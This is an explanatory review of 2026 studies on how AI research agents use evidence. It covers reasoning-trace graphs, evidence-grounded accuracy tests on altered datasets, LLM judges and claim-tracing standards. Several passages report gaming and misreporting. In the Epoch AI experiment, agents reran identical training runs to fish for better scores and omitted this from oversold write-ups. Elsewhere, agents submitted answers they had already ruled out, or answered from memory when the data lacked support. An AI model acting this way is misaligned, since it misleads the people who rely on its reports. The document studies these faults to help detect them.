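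To learn how the agents reached their answers, the team turned traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace and marked every hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment (an interpretation of a result) and commitment (an answer the agent had settled on without enough support). In a second pass, it drew arrows from hypotheses to the tests that addressed them, from tests to the evidence they yielded, and from old hypotheses to their revisions. Each mark and arrow needed a supporting quotation from the trace.

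Software then searched the graphs for patterns. For example, if no arrow leads from a piece of evidence to a judgment or a hypothesis, the software counts that evidence as unused by the agent. The table gives the share of traces in which each of several patterns appeared at least once.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence that the agent never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
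| A hypothesis that the agent never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| A contradiction that the agent left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| A revised hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Across all the annotated traces, 53% contained an untested claim, 26% contained a revision after contrary evidence, and about 7% contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

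### A contradiction in one trace

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a compound from its proton NMR spectrum, where the size of each signal reflects how many hydrogen atoms produce it. The agent proposed a compound with an isopropyl group, whose two identical methyl groups contain six equivalent hydrogens. It then used a tool to simulate the compound's spectrum. The simulated spectrum had a signal for six hydrogens at 1.46 ppm, but the measured spectrum had a signal for only three, at 1.43 ppm.

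The agent noticed the mismatch and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Soon after, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations are approximations and can have errors.

That is a poor excuse because, although a simulation can misplace a signal slightly, the number six comes from counting the atoms in the proposed structure. The agent also listed a quartet, a signal split into four peaks, as key evidence for its answer. A hydrogen next to *n* equivalent hydrogens normally gives *n* + 1 peaks, so a quartet fits one neighbouring methyl group, while an isopropyl group would have given seven peaks.

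In the graph, an arrow labelled "contradicts" runs from the agent's judgment to its hypothesis, but no arrow leads from there to a new hypothesis. Someone who saw only the submitted structure would not know that the agent had already ruled it out. In another trace, the same model requested a list of 20 candidate molecules, which included the right one, but then guessed structures one at a time without consulting the list.

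### What the percentages measure

The 68% is less serious than it sounds, because a trace counts even if the agent leaves only one result unused. An agent that collects 22 results per trace and has a 5% chance of ignoring each one will ignore at least one in 68% of traces. Claude, the most successful of the three models, may have had the highest rate because it tended to make the most tool calls. The labelling rules also counted every tool result as evidence, so some of the unused evidence may have been routine output that needed no response.

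Science News writes that the agents used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time, but that figure is a share of traces, not of the occasions on which evidence contradicted a hypothesis. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. In Claude's traces, revisions after contrary evidence were more common than unresolved contradictions. The scarcity of repeated independent tests is harder to excuse, although some tasks may not have needed them.

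Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled its own traces as well as those of the other models. Experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of its labels. However, they seem to have judged existing labels, which is a weak test for missing arrows, and evidence counts as unused when its arrow is missing. Claude was told to omit an arrow when in doubt, so the count of ignored evidence may be too high. The paper's appendix also contains two incompatible sets of figures. In the table, Claude revises a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of traces, but in the accompanying text the figure is 4%, perhaps because the text describes an earlier round of labelling.

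A trace contains only what the agent wrote, so it cannot prove that an answer came from the data or that a result the agent never mentioned had no influence on the answer.

The study has no human baseline, so it can't establish whether agents ignore more evidence than chemists do. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares LLMs with humans on a different task, proposing hypotheses about puzzles from published preprints. Every model was far less likely than the human authors to suggest that an expected effect was absent. The task didn't test what models do with results, but an agent that seldom considers "no effect" may also be slow to recognize it.

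### Whether the scaffold matters

Krishnan and Jablonka's team also estimated how much of an agent's success depends on the model and how much on the scaffold. It first gave each model questions about the facts and the kinds of inference that each domain requires. It then estimated the model's ability, θ, with a formula from educational testing:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1 and the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%.

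A second statistical model used these abilities, together with the task and the scaffold, to predict how often the agents succeeded. The base model accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that this statistical model could explain, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks.

The figures also depend on what the team compared. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is much weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the two scaffolds were both simple and differed mainly in whether the agent wrote out its reasoning. The team left out scaffolds with separate planners, searchable memories or several cooperating agents. More varied scaffolds could have produced a much larger figure than 1.5%.

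The team's second reason to doubt that scaffolds can help came from starting some agents partway through a task, by replaying steps from an earlier successful run. In the domains that required hypotheses, the first one or two good steps made little difference, and success rose only when the agent received nearly the whole solution. When agents in two of these domains received the late steps of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less. The agents evidently tended to continue whatever line of reasoning they were given. But replaying steps does not test software that stops an agent after each result and makes it state what has changed, as some proposed protocols would, so the evidence does not fully support the conclusion that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the problem.

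### Whether a bad process spoils the result

The team concludes that the knowledge such agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". Jablonka told Science News that in science you typically can't trust a result unless you also trust the process behind it. A new research problem has no known answer to check a result against, so readers can often judge only the process. An agent that ignores contrary evidence may get one problem right by luck and then get the next one wrong.

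But a result can gain support from later tests. Scientists have always tested ideas that they reached through poor reasoning and found some of them to be right. If a chemist synthesizes the structure an agent proposed and measures a matching spectrum, the proposal is well supported however the agent arrived at it. The team's conclusion applies to claims supported only by the agent's own run.

The study also found the same reasoning patterns in the domains where agents nearly always succeeded, so the patterns alone cannot identify an unreliable agent. They may matter more when a task requires choosing between hypotheses. Krishnan advises using agents for well-defined tasks "where we know exactly what we want".

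All three models were old by late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) described abilities relevant to AI research as improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Finding out whether newer models still leave as much evidence unused would require running them on the same tasks.

### Newer models and human experts

More recently, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something close to this with both models and human experts. It gave them eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or person being tested (the Researcher) decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. The same agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and reported back for every Researcher. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training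 AI models.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and compared each model with the best expert attempt. They take the final score of whichever run did worse and ask how much computing time each side needed to reach it:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If the expert needed 40 hours to reach that score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The computing time includes only the experiments, not the model's own thinking.

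An agent that ignored its results would be unlikely to do so well. Part of the advantage could come from knowing good methods at the start, since a strong first attempt also saves computing time. But recent models kept improving their solutions late in their runs. Claude Fable 5.1 improved its chosen solution after the thirtieth hour in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5.

The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then dismissed any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed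 one thing at a time.

The tasks gave the Researcher unusually clear feedback, because software scored each solution and reported the score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the rule that produced them. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier then fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the scores. Still, much scientific work, such as proposing a chemical structure, has no such score.

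*TasteVal* also offers some evidence that the scaffold, the software around a model, can affect how the model runs experiments. One version of the scaffold made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments. The model then often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and listed in advance what would make it stop an experiment. It used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may be due to chance.

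None of the models' solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn labelled contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, and 72% of them combined known methods, so this is not evidence that the models were less inventive than people.

### Write-ups that oversell the results

Agents did much worse, and their reports were misleading, when the goal was to invent a new method instead of getting a better score with any method. David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Owen and Bye compared the results with a technique that people had recently published and that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

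On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. However, its method slowed training, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the better scores, which makes a useless method look good. If chance alone moves the score by a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the true level. The transcripts show that both models recognized the problem. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model from during training). Its write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

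The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods they drew on. Owen and Bye say the reports "weren't directly untrue", so a reader who checked each sentence might have found nothing false, but would still have misjudged what the agents had achieved.

In the trace of the unknown compound, Claude saw contrary evidence but did not act on it. Fable 5 and Sol understood how their repeated runs would affect the scores, but left most of that out of their reports. Owen and Bye don't know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the reason, anyone relying on such a report needs the full record of runs, including failed ones.

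Later models did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably learned the published technique in training, and Astra, which scored highest, based its method on part of that technique without saying so. These are only a few attempts on one problem, but they fit the assessment in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, and that such tasks are only a narrow part of research. They also help reconcile the two experiments, because in *TasteVal* a hidden test set determined the final score, so a lucky run was less likely to be mistaken for progress and a persuasive write-up could not raise the score.

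### Right results with wrong explanations

An agent can also report a real result and explain it wrongly. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines 28 runs in which agents worked with a simulated light sensor of the kind neutrino observatories use in glacial ice. The agents had to find a way to tell muons from electrons by when their light reaches the sensor. Physicists already know a good way to do this. They can compare the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first, which is higher for muons.

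In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and in 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models, the agent reached a result that looked right but defended it with physics that its own data contradicted.

In one of the Claude runs, the instructions included a false hint that electrons produce more early light. The agent tested the hint, rejected it, and chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times. It argued that a muon's long track spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. If so, the difference between the particles should be largest when the track passes close to the sensor. But the measure failed at 10 metres, the closest distance, where the agent's own table had a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons. It did separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres, mainly because of a few late photons that had little to do with the length of the track.

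The choice of time window led three other Claude runs to conclude wrongly that electrons produce a sharper initial flash than muons. The agents measured the share of light in roughly the first quarter of each event, and at 10 metres this share was higher for electrons. But electrons produced about eight times as many photons at that distance, so a few late photons stretched the whole event and most of the light fell in its first quarter. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the share was higher for muons, at 0.37 compared with 0.17 for electrons.

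Instructions to be careful had mixed effects. When the prompt required a section on what could be wrong, none of five Claude runs had a faulty mechanism, compared with three of five under an open-ended prompt. However, four of the five runs with the required section switched from arrival times to measures the prompt had not asked about, such as the number of photons. Both Gemini runs with the same instructions had a faulty mechanism. Because there were so few runs and only one person coded them, the paper can show that such errors happen but not how often.

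*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* proposes a check that takes little effort. The reviewer uses the agent's explanation to predict what should happen in a setting the agent did not use as support, then compares the prediction with data from that setting. For instance, if the spread of a muon's light comes from the length of its track, that spread should clearly exceed an electron's at 10 metres. This check flagged four of the seven faulty explanations, using data already in the agents' own results. To catch the other three, a reviewer had to recalculate the measure that physicists already knew to be sound, which is not possible for a new discovery.

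The checks came after the runs had been coded, so seven out of seven is not a detection rate for new cases. The checks can also only reject an explanation, not confirm it, because a wrong mechanism will pass if it happens to predict the right order at every distance tested.

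## Testing whether an answer depends on the data

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a file of gene activity in individual cells from human hamstring tendon. They asked it which of four genes identified the endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The correct answer was PECAM1, but they had deleted that gene from the file. The model wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list", but it still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and got full marks.

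The answer was right, but it lacked evidence grounding. An answer has evidence grounding if it depends on the data supplied and changes when those data change. People who give an agent new data usually want to know what those data show. An agent that reports what was already known will look accurate until the data contain something new.

The same thing happens in ordinary use. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on AI agents in the Earth sciences, describes an answer that put an inland city about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast. The figure was roughly right, but it was not in the data supplied to the model. The model had produced it from memory, and nothing in the answer distinguished it from the numbers taken from the data.

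### Three versions of each dataset

The tendon question comes from BAISBench, a benchmark for agents that analyse biological data, introduced in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2025). Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn the findings of 41 published studies into 193 multiple-choice questions. The agent receives a study's data, and software compares its choice with the published finding. The best agent did about as well as graduate-level bioinformaticians. Luo and colleagues meant to test discovery from data, but a model that already knows the biology may be able to answer without using the data.

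For each question, Zhang and Li chose a simple statistic that settles the answer from the data. For a gene g in the tendon question, it is

s(g) = mean activity of g in endothelial cells − mean activity of g in all other cells

The data support whichever option has the highest value. Zhang and Li pre-registered these statistics so they could not later pick ones that suited the results. They then made three altered versions of each dataset.

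| Version | Edit to the tendon data | Answer the data support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged in substance | Shuffle the order of cells and genes, rename the donors | PECAM1 |
| Evidence withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | None |
| Evidence reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 |

Recomputing the statistic on every file confirmed that each edit had the intended effect. Other questions needed different edits, such as removing the healthy comparison group or most cells of one type.

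A single statistic could settle only 22 of the 193 questions. Zhang and Li dropped four of these because the original data did not support the official answer, leaving 18. For one of the four, the benchmark's files lacked a gene that the question depended on.

Agents can also detect a swap from clues that have nothing to do with biology. During development, one agent did so from a file name left inside a compressed file. Zhang and Li therefore rewrote every file, including the originals, with the same program to remove such clues. The agents also had no web access.

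In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) had already tried this kind of swap on one task. They exchanged two labels in data on tumour cells, and many models changed them back to fit the expected biology. Zhang and Li test more questions, confirm each edit, and also examine whether the benchmark's scores reward agents for following the evidence.

### What a single run cannot show

Zhang and Li prove that one run cannot establish that an answer is grounded in the evidence. For any trace and answer, there are two possible agents that would both produce them on the original data but would respond differently from each other if the data changed.

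Suppose two agents receive the original tendon data. Both calculate the activity of the four genes, find that PECAM1 has the highest value and answer PECAM1. One would answer PAX7 if PAX7 had the highest value, while the other would run the same code and answer PECAM1 whatever the result. Their records are identical, so a judge who sees only those records must reach the same verdict on both and will be wrong about one of them. Repeating the run with the same data or reading the trace more closely doesn't help, because the agents differ only in what they would do with other data.

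The proof rules out certainty, but a single correct answer can still be good evidence that an agent used the data if the answer would have been hard to guess. The three Claude models in the study answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without any data. A correct answer is therefore only about 1.14 times as likely from an agent with the data as from one without them (0.95/0.83), which is very weak evidence that the agent used them. If an agent without the data would get the right number only once in 1,000 tries, a correct answer would be strong evidence.

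### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Changing the data reveals what one run cannot. Zhang and Li's measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), compares an agent's run on the original data with its runs on the withdrawn and reversed versions:

EGA = P(right on the original, and reacts to withdrawal, and follows the reversal)

An agent reacts to withdrawal if it changes its answer or says that the question cannot be answered from the data. It follows the reversal if it switches to the option that the altered data support. The version that is unchanged in substance is a control. Answers on this version matched answers on the original data 98% of the time. Two runs on the original data matched each other equally often, so chance explains few of the changed answers on the other versions.

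The same comparison sorts correct answers by how the agent seems to have reached them.

| Route | When the evidence is withdrawn | When the evidence is reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derived | Reacts | Follows the data |
| Eliminated | Keeps its answer | Follows the data |
| Recalled | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer |

Some correct answers fit none of these routes, for example when the agent reacts to the withdrawal but ignores the reversal. Only derived answers count towards EGA. On the tendon question, all 16 runs by six agents were correct on the original data, so the accuracy was 100%. Three runs fit the derived pattern, two the eliminated pattern and 11 the recalled pattern, so the EGA was 19%.

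These labels describe an agent's behaviour and do not reveal its reasoning. Whether elimination should count against an agent is also debatable. If one of four options must be right and the data rule out three, choosing the fourth is a sound use of the data. About one in five of the Claude models' correct answers fit this pattern, and counting them would raise EGA from 41% to about 60%.

### Most answers were available without the data

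Each model in the table ran three times on every version of the 18 questions. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | EGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
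| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

When Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the Claude models still scored 77% on the benchmark. The models stated that the data could not settle the question in only 35% of these runs, and they gave the official answer anyway in 84% of the runs where they stated this. When the evidence supported another option, they chose it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

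Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest EGA, partly because it changed its answer after withdrawal without saying that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of EGA that requires agents to say so, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. With only 18 questions, the ranking is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's 52% on reversed evidence is 30% to 74%.

The 83% score without data probably overstates how much of the whole benchmark models can answer from memory. In *HeurekaBench* (2026), GPT-5 answered 53% of the BAISBench questions without data. GPT-5 is an older model, which may explain part of the gap, but the 18 questions also include many about well-known marker genes, and the Claude models answered those correctly 96% of the time without data.

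Tests that use medical images have the same problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, and four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The models often described the missing images in detail. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images, and it outscored radiologists on the benchmark's test questions.

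### Hiding the gene names

An agent might ignore reversed evidence because it cannot analyse the data well, or because its answer comes from prior knowledge. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions and their data with codes such as G21386. The measurements stayed the same, but the agent could no longer answer from knowledge of what the gene usually does.

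| Claude models, ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

Without the data or the names, the models did little better than chance. With the data but still without the names, they were almost as accurate as before, so they could do the analysis. They also followed reversed evidence far more often, which suggests that their knowledge of the genes had interfered with their use of the data. The GPT models' results changed in much the same way.

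Withdrawing the evidence was still a problem because agents could answer by elimination. They checked the three genes left in the file, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one.

This is good evidence that prior knowledge matters, but Zhang and Li acknowledge that names can also influence an analysis in other ways. In another of their comparisons, covering all 18 questions, the Claude models followed reversed evidence in 62% of the runs where they had known the answer without data, and in 57% of the rest. If prior knowledge were the only obstacle, the first figure should be clearly lower. But the questions differ in other ways, so the experiment with hidden names is the better test.

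Tests with altered laws of physics give more mixed results. In *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), models had to work out either a classic law or a changed version of it from simulated experiments. With four observations, GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula in 67% of runs for the classic laws and in none for the changed ones. The team suspects that familiar laws interfered. But when Astra also received a formula that combined both versions, and only had to determine which one applied, it succeeded in 82% of runs for the classic laws and 88% for the changed ones. It could evidently identify an unfamiliar law as the right one, so much of its difficulty was probably in finding the formula.

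### Why the benchmark and the LLM judges missed it

BAISBench compares an agent's choice with the published finding, whichever version of the data the agent receives. An agent that follows reversed evidence therefore loses marks. Zhang and Li calculated the probability that a run following the reversal would outscore one that didn't, counting ties as half. This probability should be close to 1, but with the benchmark's score it was 0.11.

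This shows that the score measures agreement with the published answer, and that a high score is not evidence that an agent used the data. It does not mean the marking is wrong in normal use, because Luo and colleagues never intended their answers for altered data.

LLM judges could in principle do better because they also receive a shortened trace, including any admission that a gene is missing. Zhang and Li tested two such judges, and the same probability was 0.12 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.10 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both judges were given the official answer but were not told that the data had changed, and they gave higher marks to answers that matched the official one.

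In one case, Zhang and Li deleted the gene TMPRSS2 from the data. Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the gene was absent and described its answer as "a low-confidence extrapolation" that relied partly on prior knowledge. The benchmark gave the answer full marks, and the Opus judge gave it 6 out of 10. The judge's mark fell to 2 after Zhang and Li instructed it that matching the official answer was not enough and that answers unsupported by the agent's own analysis must score low. Across all runs that both judges graded, this instruction raised the probability from 0.12 to 0.83 for Opus and from 0.10 to 0.73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

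*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined solutions to difficult science problems and found that, depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct came from invalid shortcuts such as guessing or trying out numbers. Even a well-instructed judge that reads the solutions would miss any shortcut the model left out of them.

Each agent had to state how well the data supported its answer. After a reversal, 84% of runs that followed the data claimed full support, compared with 13% of runs that kept the original answer. A scientist who read these statements would often be warned that an answer did not follow the data, which the score does not show.

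Agents also did better when Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The Claude models never chose it with the original data, but they chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence, and their score on those versions fell from 77% to 31%. Some of the original failures therefore occurred because the format required a choice, much as ordinary benchmarks reward guessing.

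An agent can also score zero when its answer depends on the data. Zhang and Li used four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark with synthetic data, so there was little published knowledge to recall. In one problem, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference between patients and controls at 1.87, when the true value was 2.40. After Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, it answered −1.87, when the true value was −2.40. Its answer correctly changed sign, but it scored zero both times because its estimates were too far off. Across the four problems, the Claude models' answers changed as they should have in 53% of runs. Two runs on the same data agreed only 47% of the time, so random variation probably explains many of the failures to change correctly.

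### When a scientist should distrust the data

A good scientist does not believe every dataset. In 2011, physicists at the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The result contradicted special relativity and turned out to come from faulty equipment. An agent that keeps a well-established answer when a data file contradicts it may be showing the same judgment.

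In one reversal, for example, Zhang and Li moved the activity of the rhodopsin gene from rods to cones, two types of light-sensitive cell in the eye. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the gene's column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. Suppose a biologist is 99.9% sure that rods are the right answer and knows that 1% of datasets have mislabelled genes. The contradictory data could be due to a labelling error (probability 0.999 × 0.01) or to a real exception (0.001 × 0.99). The error is about ten times as likely, so Sonnet's answer was reasonable. If the biologist were only 90% sure, a real exception would be 11 times as likely as an error, and cones would be the better answer.

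EGA gives no credit for a well-argued refusal to follow the data, so it counts Sonnet's answer as a failure. But such refusals do not explain most of the results. Zhang and Li report that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Even when a reversal would not look odd to a biologist, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, agents followed it only 67% of the time.

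The OPERA physicists reported the speed they had measured even though they had expected a different one. King would hold AI scientists to a similar standard, arguing that they should need an explicit scientific reason to delete suspicious data because an outlier may be the first observation of something new. An agent could meet this standard by reporting what the file shows, what that contradicts and why the agent suspects an error.

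Distrust of data is also a problem when it depends on which conclusion the data support. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) gave four agents identical synthetic health records and asked whether an exposure, which was alcohol in some runs and a COVID-19 vaccine in others, caused throat cancer. The data contained a real harmful effect. GLM-5.2 found it in every alcohol run but in only 12% of the vaccine runs.

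An analyst may reasonably demand more evidence against a vaccine than against alcohol. To see whether that explained the difference, Yang looked at how the agents reached their conclusions. The records included doctors' visits and medication use after the exposure, and wrongly adjusting for these hid part of the harm. GLM-5.2 relied on this adjustment in 72% of the vaccine runs and 40% of the alcohol runs. In a second dataset, where the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment created a false effect, GLM-5.2 relied on it in none of the vaccine runs and 20% of the alcohol runs. A consistent view about how to analyse vaccines would not reverse like this, so the agent seems to have favoured whichever method gave the expected result. GPT-5.6 Sol never relied on the faulty adjustment in either dataset, so this behaviour is not inevitable.

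Agents are also poor at spotting suspicious data. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), agents reviewed a manuscript whose fabricated results all ended in the same digits, and only Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code noticed. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) inserted false but plausible results into simulated neuroscience projects. Many models judged these results about as well as chance when asked about them in isolation, and sometimes did worse during a project. Those models were older, and the study had no human comparison, so it is hard to know how many of the false results an expert would have caught.

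EGA does not measure whether the data are right. An agent that treated every file as correct would score well on it, but would also accept data from the blood-pressure monitors that read 7 mmHg too high.

### Checking an answer without an answer key

Zhang and Li needed a known answer for each version, and they built every version by hand. They covered only questions that one simple statistic can answer, so their percentages may not apply to larger analyses. Scientists with new data don't know the correct answer in advance, but they can still remove the evidence from the data and see whether the agent's answer changes.

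Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, do this by shuffling each column of a table separately. Every column keeps its values, but any relationship between columns disappears. An agent based on GPT-5.2 answered a yes-or-no question about each dataset on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), 100 times with the real data and 100 times with shuffled data. Some runs also hid the column names or began with a claim that the answer was yes. The team then measured how much the two sets of answers overlapped:

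overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_shuffled are the distributions of the answers. An overlap near 1 means the agent answers in much the same way whether or not the data contain evidence. The team considers a "yes" well supported if the average answer on the real data is clearly above 50 and the overlap is below 0.2.

Five of the 11 datasets passed both checks. In five others, the agent's average answer was no, so there was no false claim to catch, although a single run might have produced one. The method helped with the remaining dataset, on Californian schools, where the average answer was a weak yes, at 55.8, but the overlap of 0.28 was too high to trust that answer.

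Two hundred runs per question is a lot, but a few runs on shuffled data would expose an agent that finds the expected effect every time. The check cannot detect a faulty analysis of real relationships. If an agent mistakes a correlation for a cause, shuffling the data removes the correlation and the agent's answer changes, so the mistaken conclusion passes the check.

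## A proposed standard for tracing each claim to its evidence

An agent can base its conclusions on the right data and still write a report that is slow to check, because few reports show which passage or result supports which sentence. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that tracing claims to their evidence has become the bottleneck in machine-written research. An agent writes a report in minutes, but a careful reader then has to find the support for each main claim, notice what the agent left out and work out where the sources disagree.

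The proposed Auditable Autonomous Research standard is a set of measures of how easily readers can trace each claim to its evidence. An agent is auditable under this proposal if independent reviewers can verify its claims with much less effort than the agent needed to generate them. The reviewers may use only the report, the cited sources and a structured record that links the two. Its proposers call it a standard, but *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) cites several rival formats, including a draft that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that has no formal standing there.

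### What logs and search leave out

Many agents already log their searches, tool calls and code. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, publishes PROV, a general format for such records. PROV describes entities such as files and texts, the activities that use or produce them, and the people or programs responsible. For a machine-written review of the blood-pressure drug, a PROV record might show that the agent retrieved the trial paper and that a summarizing step used it to produce the third paragraph, but it would not show whether that paragraph reports the trial's result correctly.

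Rasheed and colleagues also call PROV a possible foundation, so they object mainly to what current records contain. *LEDGER* (2026) describes logs and PROV as a layer that records what happened, and proposes a second layer that organizes those records around claims.

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose report credits a new method with a gain of 4.2 percentage points in accuracy, while the experiment's log records a smaller gain or none. In an ordinary log, the claim appears in one of the model's replies and the evidence is a file path in a tool's output. If the software stores the claim as a separate record, linked to the result and labelled "contradicted", a reviewer can list all the contradicted claims without reading every reply.

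Search doesn't supply the missing link either. Retrieval systems usually compare the vectors of two texts by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Comparing two vectors gives the same result in either direction, but one statement can support another without the reverse being true. "The drug lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg" implies "The drug lowered systolic pressure", but not the reverse. A trial that found no effect mentions the same drug and condition as the claim, so its vector is also close to the claim's. A search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" can therefore return papers that demonstrate the effect, papers that refute it and papers about something else that mention both.

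Rasheed and colleagues conclude that larger or better-trained models cannot fix this mismatch. This holds for the similarity score but not necessarily for the whole system, because an LLM processes the retrieved passages before it writes. OpenScholar's reranker also processes each passage together with the question. Both could in principle distinguish a refutation from a confirmation, so the question is how often they do.

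### How often a citation supports its sentence

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measured this by putting 303 questions to nine public search and research tools. They split each answer into statements and built two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. Grid C has a 1 wherever the statement cites the source, and grid S has a 1 wherever the source supports the statement. Multiplying the grids cell by cell leaves a 1 only where a citation is right:

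citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS

For example, if an answer has seven citations and four are correct, its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. If the sources support its statements in ten places, the four correct citations cover four of those ten, so its citation thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

The table gives results from August 2025 for five research agents and one ordinary search mode.

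| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarize citation accuracy as ranging from 40% to 80% across systems, although GPT-5 with web search falls below that range. They also give Gemini's accuracy as 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the table.

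The last column is harder to trust. Perplexity's answers had about six citations each, so if 58% were accurate, three or four per answer pointed to real support. Yet almost none of its relevant statements had any support. GPT-5 filled in the support grid, and its labels correlated with people's at only 0.62 on the 100 cases that both labelled. These systems have changed since, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

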